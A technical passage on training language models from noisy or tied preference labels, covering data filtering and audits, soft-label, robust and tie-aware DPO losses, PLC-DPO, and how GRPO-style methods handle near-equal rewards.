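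The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favored the right answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and put the pair near the top of the list. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, which is below average. But the score would also be 0.7 if the reward model were right and the policy wrong by the same margins, so the method can drop some of the policy's worst mistakes.

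*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) keeps only the pairs whose margins fall in the central 95%, on the grounds that very easy and very hard pairs teach the model less.

### Should suspicious labels be flipped or removed?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Their most reliable method has six public reward models vote on each pair and acts when more than half prefer the rejected answer. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to Llama-3-8B after DPO:

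| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove the pairs | Flip the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping helped on only one. When Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label can't repair such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

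Before DPO, the models were trained to imitate the chosen answers, so flipping a label also changed which answer they learned to copy. This may partly explain the steep drop on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

Flipping labels has worked elsewhere. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and the 20% in a set of Reddit summaries that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and DPO results improved on both datasets. But success also depends on how the errors are found. When Yeh and Li flipped the HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest margins from reward models trained on the same data, they got worse results than with no cleaning.

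The win-tie rate, one of their measures, is the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data wins or ties against the original. Because it includes ties, it can exceed 50% even if the model hasn't improved. If the judge calls 30% of comparisons a tie, an exact copy of the original model would score 65%. On UltraFeedback, removing the lowest-margin 10–40% of pairs produced win-tie rates of 58–68%, but the average reward was below the original model's every time.

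### When to pay for more labels

A second opinion can distinguish a slip from a real preference, but the closest pairs are not necessarily the best place to buy one. If raters' errors are independent, a majority of three does this:

| Chance that one rater is right | Chance that a majority of three is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 75% | 84% | 9 points |
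| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

Extra labels therefore help most with pairs that are difficult but not impossible to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-labeled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so two more labels for each of 10,000 pairs would cost roughly $2,000 to $14,000.

A developer can also choose which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large pool of answers for each prompt and spending the labeling budget on the most informative pairs. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new answers during training, and found random selection hard to beat. A developer should try random selection before adopting a more elaborate method.

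### What filtering costs

Filtering always loses data, though the loss may not matter if the data are repetitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved a reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The loss can matter more for small datasets. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that dropping low-confidence labels shrank the dataset faster than it improved the labels, and kept every pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also argues that a reversed pair still contains useful information, and changes the loss instead of discarding the pair. It cites earlier work on ROPO, which combines repeated filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels.

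Keeping only pairs with wide margins also skews the training set toward easy distinctions. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the tenth of pairs with the widest margins quickly reached a loss near zero by learning superficial patterns. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that training only on hard pairs improves accuracy on some tasks but lowers it on others. On the Skywork data, their reward model trained on hard pairs scored 77.9% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 64.3% for one trained on random pairs. But it scored 61.4% on reasoning, well below the 83.5% from the full dataset.

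The filter can also pass on its own biases to the training data. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. A reward model that favors length will give wider margins to the 600. If the filter keeps 80% of those pairs and 40% of the others, the share in which the longer answer wins rises from 60% to 75% without any change to the labels.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate by 16.4 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 12.0. The developers of LLM-jp-4 limit this problem by excluding pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This rule doesn't address other biases, such as a preference for confident wording. If the same model filters the data and judges the result, answers that fit its biases will be counted as improvements.

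### How to audit the dropped pairs

Yeh and Li point out that nobody knows the true labels in these datasets, so their benchmark can't measure how many good pairs a filter throws away. A developer can estimate this by having people check a sample:

1. **Draw the sample.** Take about 200 dropped pairs and 100 kept ones at random. If some groups matter especially, such as code or large negative margins, sample each group separately and weight the results by its size.
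2. **Hide the evidence.** Mix the dropped and kept pairs, shuffle the order of the answers, and remove the original labels and the filter's scores.
3. **Get two independent verdicts.** Raters should be able to choose A, B, "equal", "depends on taste", "bad prompt or both answers bad" or "cannot judge". They should write one sentence explaining any winner.
4. **Compare the verdicts with the original labels.** Send disagreements to a third rater, then sort the pairs as in the table below.
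5. **Estimate the loss.** If 60 of the 200 dropped pairs had a clear winner and a correct label, the filter is discarding sound pairs about 30% of the time, with a 95% interval of 24% to 37%. If it dropped 10,000 pairs, about 3,000 of them were sound.
6. **Look for a tilt.** Compare how often the longer answer wins among all the dropped pairs and all the kept ones. Do the same for refusals, topics and languages.
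7. **Test the filter in training.** Compare the filtered set with the full set and with a random subset of the same size, using several random seeds. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) uses this design, with five seeds matched across methods.

| What the raters find | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|
| The answers are equal | Record a tie, and drop the pair if the loss can't use ties |
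| The original label is wrong | Correct it |
| The label is right but the difference is subtle | Restore the pair |
| The choice depends on taste | Collect more votes and use a soft label |
| The prompt or both answers are bad | Leave it out |
| The raters cannot judge | Send it to an expert |

*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a label that such an audit should catch. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer marked as better started with the correct number, then added a long series of unrelated problems and wrong solutions.

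The developer can also use the sample to decide whether to change the filter. If most of the sound pairs it dropped are about code, the developer can exempt code or use a scoring model that judges code better. If the sound pairs are spread evenly across topics and make up a third of what the filter drops, the obvious next test is a lower cutoff.

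## Training a policy on tied and doubtful comparisons

Filters miss some doubtful pairs, so the training method has to handle them too. Plain DPO handles them badly because it keeps pushing the two answers apart, whether all ten raters preferred the winner or only six did. The slope of its loss is −σ(−d), where d is the winner's reward margin, and it moves toward zero as the margin grows but never reaches it.

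A soft label q, the probability that the winner really is better, gives the margin a place to stop:

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

The slope is now σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, which means a margin of log(q / (1 − q)). In terms of the policy's own probabilities, Chen and colleagues give the ideal result as the reference model's ratio of winner to loser, multiplied by (q / (1 − q))^(1/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, this gives:

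| Soft label q | Best margin | Change in the ratio of winner to loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 58 times higher |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 59,000 times higher |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion times higher |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

These factors look enormous because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Over 200 tokens, a factor of 58 is a change of about 2% per token.

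A soft label based on only a few votes is imprecise. If six of ten votes favor one response, the best margin could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.6. If all ten do, the best margin again has no limit. One simple remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which turns 10–0 into 11–1 and gives a best margin of 2.4.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Most pairs have only one label, so a developer who wants to allow for labeling errors has to make assumptions about those errors. Three well-known losses are based on different assumptions.

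Label-smoothed DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that every label has the same chance p of being wrong. It is the soft-label loss with q set to 1 − p for every pair. With p at 0.1, the loss for every pair is lowest at a margin of 2.20, which is too wide for a toss-up and too narrow for a pair on which everyone would agree.

Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), also assumes that a known share p of labels was reversed at random, but tries to cancel the effect of the reversals:

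loss = [ −(1 − p) log σ(d) + p log σ(−d) ] / (1 − 2p)

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the plain DPO loss on the correct labels. But the correction works only on average, across many similar pairs. For a single pair that the policy sees repeatedly, the loss has no minimum and is steeper than plain DPO's. With p at 0.1 and a margin of 3, its slope is −0.17, compared with −0.05 for plain DPO.

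IPO, which Azar and colleagues published in 2024, drops the Bradley-Terry model and gives every pair the same fixed target:

loss = ( d/β − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. If identical pairs carry conflicting labels, the margin settles at q − 0.5, where q is the share of labels favoring A, so it is 0.1 when 60% of labels favor A. IPO therefore limits how far a single label can pull the policy, but it still gives a tie with a made-up winner the same target as a clear win.

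| Loss | Best margin for a pair with one label | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | No limit | The label is right |
| Label-smoothed, p = 0.1 | 2.20 | All labels are equally doubtful |
| Robust, p = 0.1 | No limit | Random reversals at a known rate |
| IPO | 0.5 | No label justifies an unlimited margin |
| Soft label, q = 0.6 | 0.41 | The developer knows q for this pair |

Only the soft label separates a doubtful pair from a sound one, and it needs information that the other losses do without.

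### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO as a third outcome, using one loss based on the Rao-Kupper model and another based on the Davidson model.

For Rao-Kupper, with θ = e^α:

- win: −log σ(d − α)
- tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1)

For Davidson:

- win: log(1 + e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2))
- tie: log(1 + e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log ν

They chose θ = 3 and the equivalent of ν = 2, so that two equal answers tie half the time. The two tie losses differ in how strongly they push the margin back toward zero. When a tied pair has a margin of 2, the slope of the loss is 0.67 for Rao-Kupper, 0.38 for a soft label of 0.5 and 0.23 for Davidson. Plain DPO with a forced label on that pair has a slope of −0.12, which widens the margin further.

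For the translation tests, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with the metric BLEURT. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. For plain DPO, the slightly higher-scoring translation in a tied pair counted as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese–English and 800 of each for French–English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as tied, so 15% of the pairs were ties.

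They trained with many values of β and measured the KL divergence, or how far the policy had drifted from the reference model. The table gives the best score for each method, with the KL divergence in brackets. It leaves out one Chinese–English run that scored well on BLEURT by producing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
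|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

The results are clearest for Chinese–English translation. Adding ties to plain DPO lowered the best score by half a point, while the tie-aware losses kept the score and cut drift from the reference model by more than half. The lower drift makes sense because half of the translation pairs were ties, and the ideal policy for a tied pair keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the two answers.

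The other two tasks offer less support. On French–English translation, ties hardly hurt plain DPO, and the tie-aware losses did not reduce drift. The best Rao-Kupper run also produced translations 20% longer than the references. It scored 85.7 on COMET, which was not used to choose the pairs, while plain DPO scored 86.5. On summaries, the tie-aware losses did better at low drift. At a divergence of about 12, both won 68% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while plain DPO on clear pairs won 64% at a divergence of 10. But with only 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

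As a check on the summaries, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and retrained plain DPO. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within chance, which shows how little the model had learned from the forced labels. At the same β, models trained with the tie-aware losses reached 68.0% and 68.8%, though they had also moved further from the reference model.

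The biggest difference was in the margins on new pairs. After DPO on clear pairs alone, with β at 0.1, margins on tied translations averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. The average is close to zero because large errors in both directions cancel out. For individual ties, the model gave one translation a near-certain win. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. That model also correctly distinguished ties from wins 73% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on clear pairs, but it identified fewer of the clear wins (75%, against 87%).

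All of these ties came from a program's scores. BLEURT scores were used both to identify the translation ties and to evaluate the results, so a pair with similar scores counted as equal even if a translator would have preferred one translation. A developer with human-labeled ties, such as votes from Chatbot Arena, should first separate "tie" from "both are bad", because keeping the reference model's probability ratio between two bad answers does not make either less likely.

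### Letting the policy judge its own labels

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, tries to work out during training which labels are wrong. It treats each label as clean, flipped or tied, and combines three losses:

- clean: −log σ(d), the ordinary DPO loss
- flipped: −log σ(−d), DPO with the label reversed
- tied: log(1 + e^|d|), which pulls the margin toward zero

PLC-DPO computes the weights from the policy's current margin. It subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation to get a standardized margin z. A high z raises the weight on "clean", a low z raises the weight on "flipped", and a z near zero leaves the most weight on "tied". If the weights are nearly even, the method falls back on plain DPO. It also uses plain DPO alone for the first 7% of the run, because the early margins mean little.

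Subtracting the average has an odd consequence. Suppose recent margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and simplify the method's settings so that the three states start with equal weight and react equally strongly to z:

| Margin | z | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

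A pair that the policy scores as exactly equal has a margin of 0, but it looks like a flipped label because most other pairs have positive margins by that point in training. The weight on "tied" is highest for a pair with an average margin, but the three weights are equal there, so the method uses plain DPO.

Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics fit this pattern. They mixed pairs with equal scores into UltraFeedback and checked the weights from a model that had not trained on them. The average weight on "flipped" was 0.194 for these ties and 0.127 for ordinary pairs. The average weight on "tied" was nearly the same for both, at 0.094 for the ties and 0.084 for ordinary pairs. On MultiPref, the weight on "tied" was 0.081 when the raters were unanimous and 0.100 when most called a tie. Removing the tied state lowered the average win rate on four tests from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the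 flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

PLC-DPO may still handle ties well, because mixing the clean and flipped losses is equivalent to using a soft label. With equal weights, the mixed loss is lowest at a margin of zero. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against plain DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without the added ties. RE-PO, a competing method that can only keep or reverse a label, won 51.6%.

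### How the losses compare

Cho and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison of these methods. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with each loss and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of models trained with plain DPO. The table shows each loss's average win rate against DPO over seven sets of prompts, where 50% means no better than DPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
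|---|---|---|---|
| Label-smoothed DPO | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| "rDPO" | 50.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Dr. DPO (guards against unreliable pairs) | 50.8% | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| γ-PO (a different target margin for each pair) | 51.2% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| RE-PO | 53.4% | 51.3% | 44.0% |
| ROPO (filtering and a noise-aware loss) | 51.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 63.3% |

The rDPO row may not show results for robust DPO, because the paper cites a study of length bias for that baseline. The comparison also leaves out IPO and soft labels based on votes.

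Small differences in this table mean little. When Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds, it averaged only about 45% against the original DPO run on three of the prompt sets, so label smoothing's 46% is no evidence that it does worse than DPO. In the same test, PLC-DPO averaged about 60% and ROPO about 57%. Both seem to really improve on DPO, but the gap between them is less certain.

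Results also varied with the training data. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and prompts, PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate, 60.5%, followed by rDPO with 55.5%. But rDPO ranked second only because of HH-Golden, where it won 78.9% and beat PLC-DPO. It scored below 50% on the other three datasets. ROPO won 59.6% on UltraFeedback but only 39.0% on HH-Golden. On two datasets with relatively clean labels, PLC-DPO was no better than plain DPO.

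PLC-DPO's advantage was largest when many labels were wrong. After Cho and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO still beat one trained with plain DPO on the original labels in 61.9% of comparisons on 80 test questions. ROPO won 56.9%, and the other four methods in that test won 27–39%.

### The risk of trusting the policy's margin

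Using a policy's own margins to identify wrong labels can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy has learned to prefer long answers. When a rater correctly chooses a short answer over a long one, the policy's margin is negative, so the label looks flipped and PLC-DPO trains the policy to prefer the long answer even more.

Cho and colleagues tested for this in several ways. With 20% of labels reversed, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for the reversed pairs and 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time. Extending plain DPO from the first 7% of training to the first 30% hardly changed the 73% figure and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%, so early mistakes don't seem to become permanent. However, removing both the initial DPO period and the fallback to DPO cut the average on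 four tests from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

These tests reversed labels at random, so they can't show what happens when the policy and the labels disagree because of a shared habit. The weight on "flipped" also predicted when a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, would disagree with the label. But Skywork may share the policy's habits, and it was also the judge in the main comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged instead, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 56.8% on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on the 80 questions, compared with 61.4% and 76.9% on the full sets under Skywork. A developer who uses PLC-DPO should have people check a sample of the pairs with high "flipped" weights, especially those where the original winner was the shorter answer.

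### Equal and near-equal rewards in a group

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In group-based reinforcement learning, the policy writes several new answers to each prompt and is trained on their rewards. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like *SoliReward*, it calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. That is right if the answers are equally good, but the rewards may be too coarse to distinguish them. *TSPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching, points out that a reward of 1 for a correct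 final answer and 0 for anything else gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure.

Nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. The average is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. A near-tie then has as much influence as a clear win.

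GRPO scales the rewards in each group of answers to the same spread, which is a serious problem when the rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the answer's true quality plus random error, so the variance of the rewards is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, error makes up 10% of the variance. In a group of nearly equal answers, where quality has a standard deviation of only 0.02, error makes up 96%. After scaling, the second group affects the policy as much as the first, even though its reward differences are mostly error.

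Right-or-wrong rewards are much safer. With eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are, so dividing by it changes the groups' relative weight by a factor of only about 1.5. Fractional rewards don't have this protection. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a model recommends lists of items, and each list's reward is the share of people who named an item on it. If one list in eight contains an item that one person out of 40 named, and the other lists score nothing, that list has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item.

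### Changing the scale

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. This is part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the three methods differ mainly in what they do with the group's standard deviation.

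The table compares these and other options, assuming a standard deviation of 0.25 across the whole batch. The fourth row also assumes a rule that ignores any group whose rewards span 0.02 or less.

| Method | Advantages for 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 | Advantages for 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
| Subtract the average only | ±0.005 | ±0.5 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | ±0.02 | ±2 |
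| GRPO with a tie threshold of 0.02 | 0 | ±1 |
| GRPO, skipping groups with equal rewards | ±1 | ±1 |

Skipping uniform groups avoids computing updates that would be zero, but it doesn't help with near-ties, because a group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 isn't uniform.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* provides the best measurement of the first remedy. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6% and the win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It also made the model's answers slightly more varied. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the error calculation would predict.

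Other results are less favorable to dropping the division by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* reports a test on opinion-survey questions in which dividing made no clear difference with two answers per group and gave slightly worse results with four (0.207 against 0.181 without it, where lower is better). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports one run with fractional rewards and division in which the policy collapsed. Its divergence from the starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. That run had no length control, however. With length control and a different model, training was stable and dividing improved the results.

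Part of any effect may come from the size of the updates rather than from how the method treats near-ties. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantages about threefold when one answer in eight is right. For groups of 64 to 128 answers, it can shrink them up to tenfold. The penalty for drifting from the starting model then has relatively more weight. A fair comparison should therefore include retuning the learning rate and that penalty for each method.

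Dropping the division also doesn't remove the noise. In the example with an error of 0.1, the rewards of the nearly equal answers still have a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.32 for the group with real differences. The group of nearly equal answers loses about two-thirds of its influence, but what remains is still almost all error.

### Comparing the answers within a group

Another approach replaces the scores with comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame near-equal scores for a common failure in training image generators, in which rewards keep rising while the images get worse. With one reward model, the images became oversaturated, and with another they became unnaturally dark. They instead compare every pair of images in a group of eight and use each image's win rate as its reward.

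The original generator scored 61.3 on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts. Training on ordinary scores from the reward model UnifiedReward raised this to 63.6, and training on win rates instead raised it to 69.5. The largest gains were in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning. The win rates came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it compares two images, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of win rates from the benefit of a better judge.

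The method also cannot record a tie. Suppose four images are equally good and the judge, forced to choose, ranks them in an arbitrary order. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and Wang and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages run from +1.34 to −1.34. Win rates can therefore turn a four-way tie into a strong signal, just as dividing by the standard deviation does. If the judge could declare ties, and each counted as half a win, all four win rates would be 0.5 and the group would have no effect.

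*Consistency Is Not Validity*, which uses tournaments that allow ties, comes closest to that solution. It compares each argument's reward with the average reward of the others in the group. But it also subtracts a penalty for length, so two equally strong arguments can still get different rewards if one is longer. The developer has chosen this tiebreaker openly, which is better than leaving it to the judge's tendencies.

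*Expand and Prune* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It generates 24 images for a prompt and trains on the 12 with the most extreme scores, to spread out the rewards in each group. This makes sense if the scores are accurate. But if the images are nearly equal, the highest and lowest scores are the ones with the largest errors, so the policy trains on the noisiest scores.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

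Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, give each answer a range of plausible rewards instead of a single score. They set the width of the ranges with a conformal method, using labeled examples. For each pair of answers, the difference between the midpoints of their ranges counts less if the ranges are wide:

weight = λ / (h₁ + h₂ + λ)

Here h₁ and h₂ are half the widths of the two ranges, and λ controls how strongly width matters. An answer's advantage is the sum of its weighted differences from the other answers, divided by the group size. If every range has zero width, this is the same as subtracting the group average.

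The weights can change the direction of training as well as its strength. In one of the paper's examples, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, but the range for the first is wide. Subtracting the average gives the second answer an advantage of −0.007. Range-GRPO gives it +0.003, because it puts less weight on the second answer's deficit against the uncertain first answer than on its lead over the third. The true rewards were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40, so the second answer was the best. Scaling each answer's advantage up or down afterward could not have corrected the sign.

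Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on 1,024 labeled math prompts and 1,024 unlabeled prompts from other subjects:

| Method | Math tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| UARM (scales each answer's advantage by its uncertainty) | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| TraPO (selects reliable unlabeled examples) | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Training with labels for all prompts | 41.9% | 57.8% |

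The main test did not include a version that used the midpoints without the division, so it can't show how much the weights themselves contributed. A small synthetic task did include that version, which picked the best option 31.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Range-GRPO and 24.0% for midpoints with the division. These differences are only suggestive, because each method had three runs and the standard deviations were 8 to 14 points.

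Range-GRPO never treats a comparison as a tie. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the two half-widths add up to at most 1. In the main test, λ is 1, so even the most uncertain comparison keeps half its weight.

### Setting a tie threshold for rewards

A tie threshold for rewards would be a more direct remedy, but none of these studies measured its effect. A developer could choose a threshold by adapting tie calibration. Raters compare pairs of answers from the same group, with the option to call a tie. The developer then finds the reward difference below which their choices no longer favor the higher-scoring answer. If raters choose the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time when rewards differ by less than 0.02 and 65% of the time when they differ by 0.02 to 0.05, then 0.02 is a reasonable starting threshold.

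The developer should then record how many groups fall under the threshold during training. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt often become more alike, so a threshold that skipped 10% of groups at the start may skip most of them later. The remaining differences may then be too small for the reward model to measure, and the developer can look for harder prompts or a more precise reward. If raters can still tell the answers apart, the threshold is too high or the reward model doesn't capture something that people notice.
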